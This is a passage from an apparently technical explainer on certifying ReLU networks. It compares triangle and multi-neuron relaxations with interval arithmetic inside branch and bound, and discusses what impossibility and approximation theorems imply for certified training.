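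This comparison is too favourable to the stronger relaxation. Mao and colleagues count the parts for the worst splitting order. Their general proof also makes the triangle search continue until every neuron is stable, while the search with layer hulls can stop as soon as its bounds are exact. The triangle search needs far fewer parts if it splits the last neuron first. In the half where that neuron is inactive, the output is x_d, which is at most 1, so the search can discard this half immediately. In the other half, the output is the maximum of the first d − 1 inputs, and the search splits the preceding neuron next. This takes d parts, or 20 for d = 20.

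In the example with the bent path, triangles need no more parts than layer hulls. Splitting the neuron h2 divides the region at x = 0. The output is a sum of the second layer's ReLUs with positive coefficients, so its minimum depends only on their lower bounds, which the triangle describes exactly. One split with triangles therefore finds the true minimum of 1, whereas exact hulls of both layers without a split give 0. This agrees with the experiments in which β-CROWN, with a weak relaxation and many branches, certified more images than OptC2V did with a stronger relaxation and no branching.

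The location of the splits also matters. If a verifier divides the unit square only into smaller boxes, the triangle bound for max(x1, x2) never becomes exact. On a square with sides of length s in the upper right corner, the triangle bound is still 1 + s/2, and interval arithmetic gives 1 + s. Splitting on the sign of x1 − x2 cuts the unit square along its diagonal and gives the exact maximum with only two parts.

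The number of parts also doesn't include the time each one takes. Computing an exact layer hull can be intractable, and so can finding a good division into polytopes. Mao and colleagues outline an algorithm but say that designing a practical one is beyond the scope of their paper. Their result is a reason to try tighter relaxations inside branch and bound, as MN-BaB does, although MN-BaB's results against β-CROWN were mixed.

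### What the theorems leave open about trained networks

Each of these impossibility results shows that some network exists on which a given relaxation fails. They don't establish how often training produces such networks or how large the errors are. Measurements by Salman and colleagues suggest that this depends on the training method, since the triangle relaxation left a large gap on normally trained networks and a small one on networks trained for certification.

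A bound also doesn't have to be exact to be useful. If the correct class leads by 3 for every permitted image, a verifier whose bound is wrong by 2 still certifies the prediction. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* recounts an earlier theorem that for any continuous function on a bounded, closed domain and any ε > 0, there is a ReLU network that approximates the function and whose interval bounds are within ε of the true range on every box. So although interval arithmetic can't give exact bounds for any network that computes |x|, its bounds can be as close to exact as we like for a suitable network that approximates |x|. The theorem only guarantees that such a network exists. The network may be very large, and training may not find it.

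This matters for *certified training*, which trains a network to have good worst-case bounds as well as accurate predictions. In 2023, the best methods used interval arithmetic, although it restricts the network so strongly that it becomes less accurate on ordinary images. Tighter relaxations usually gave worse results. Jovanović and colleagues argued in 2022 that they make training harder to optimise because their bounds respond less smoothly or more sensitively to changes in the weights.

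*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* suggests that networks trained with tighter relaxations could perform better if someone solved these optimisation problems, because more networks would then have exact bounds. Mao and colleagues make a similar case for training with multi-neuron relaxations. Neither paper trains a network to test its conjecture. The approximation theorem gives some reason to doubt both, because it implies that good networks with nearly exact interval bounds already exist, so the difficulty may be in finding them.
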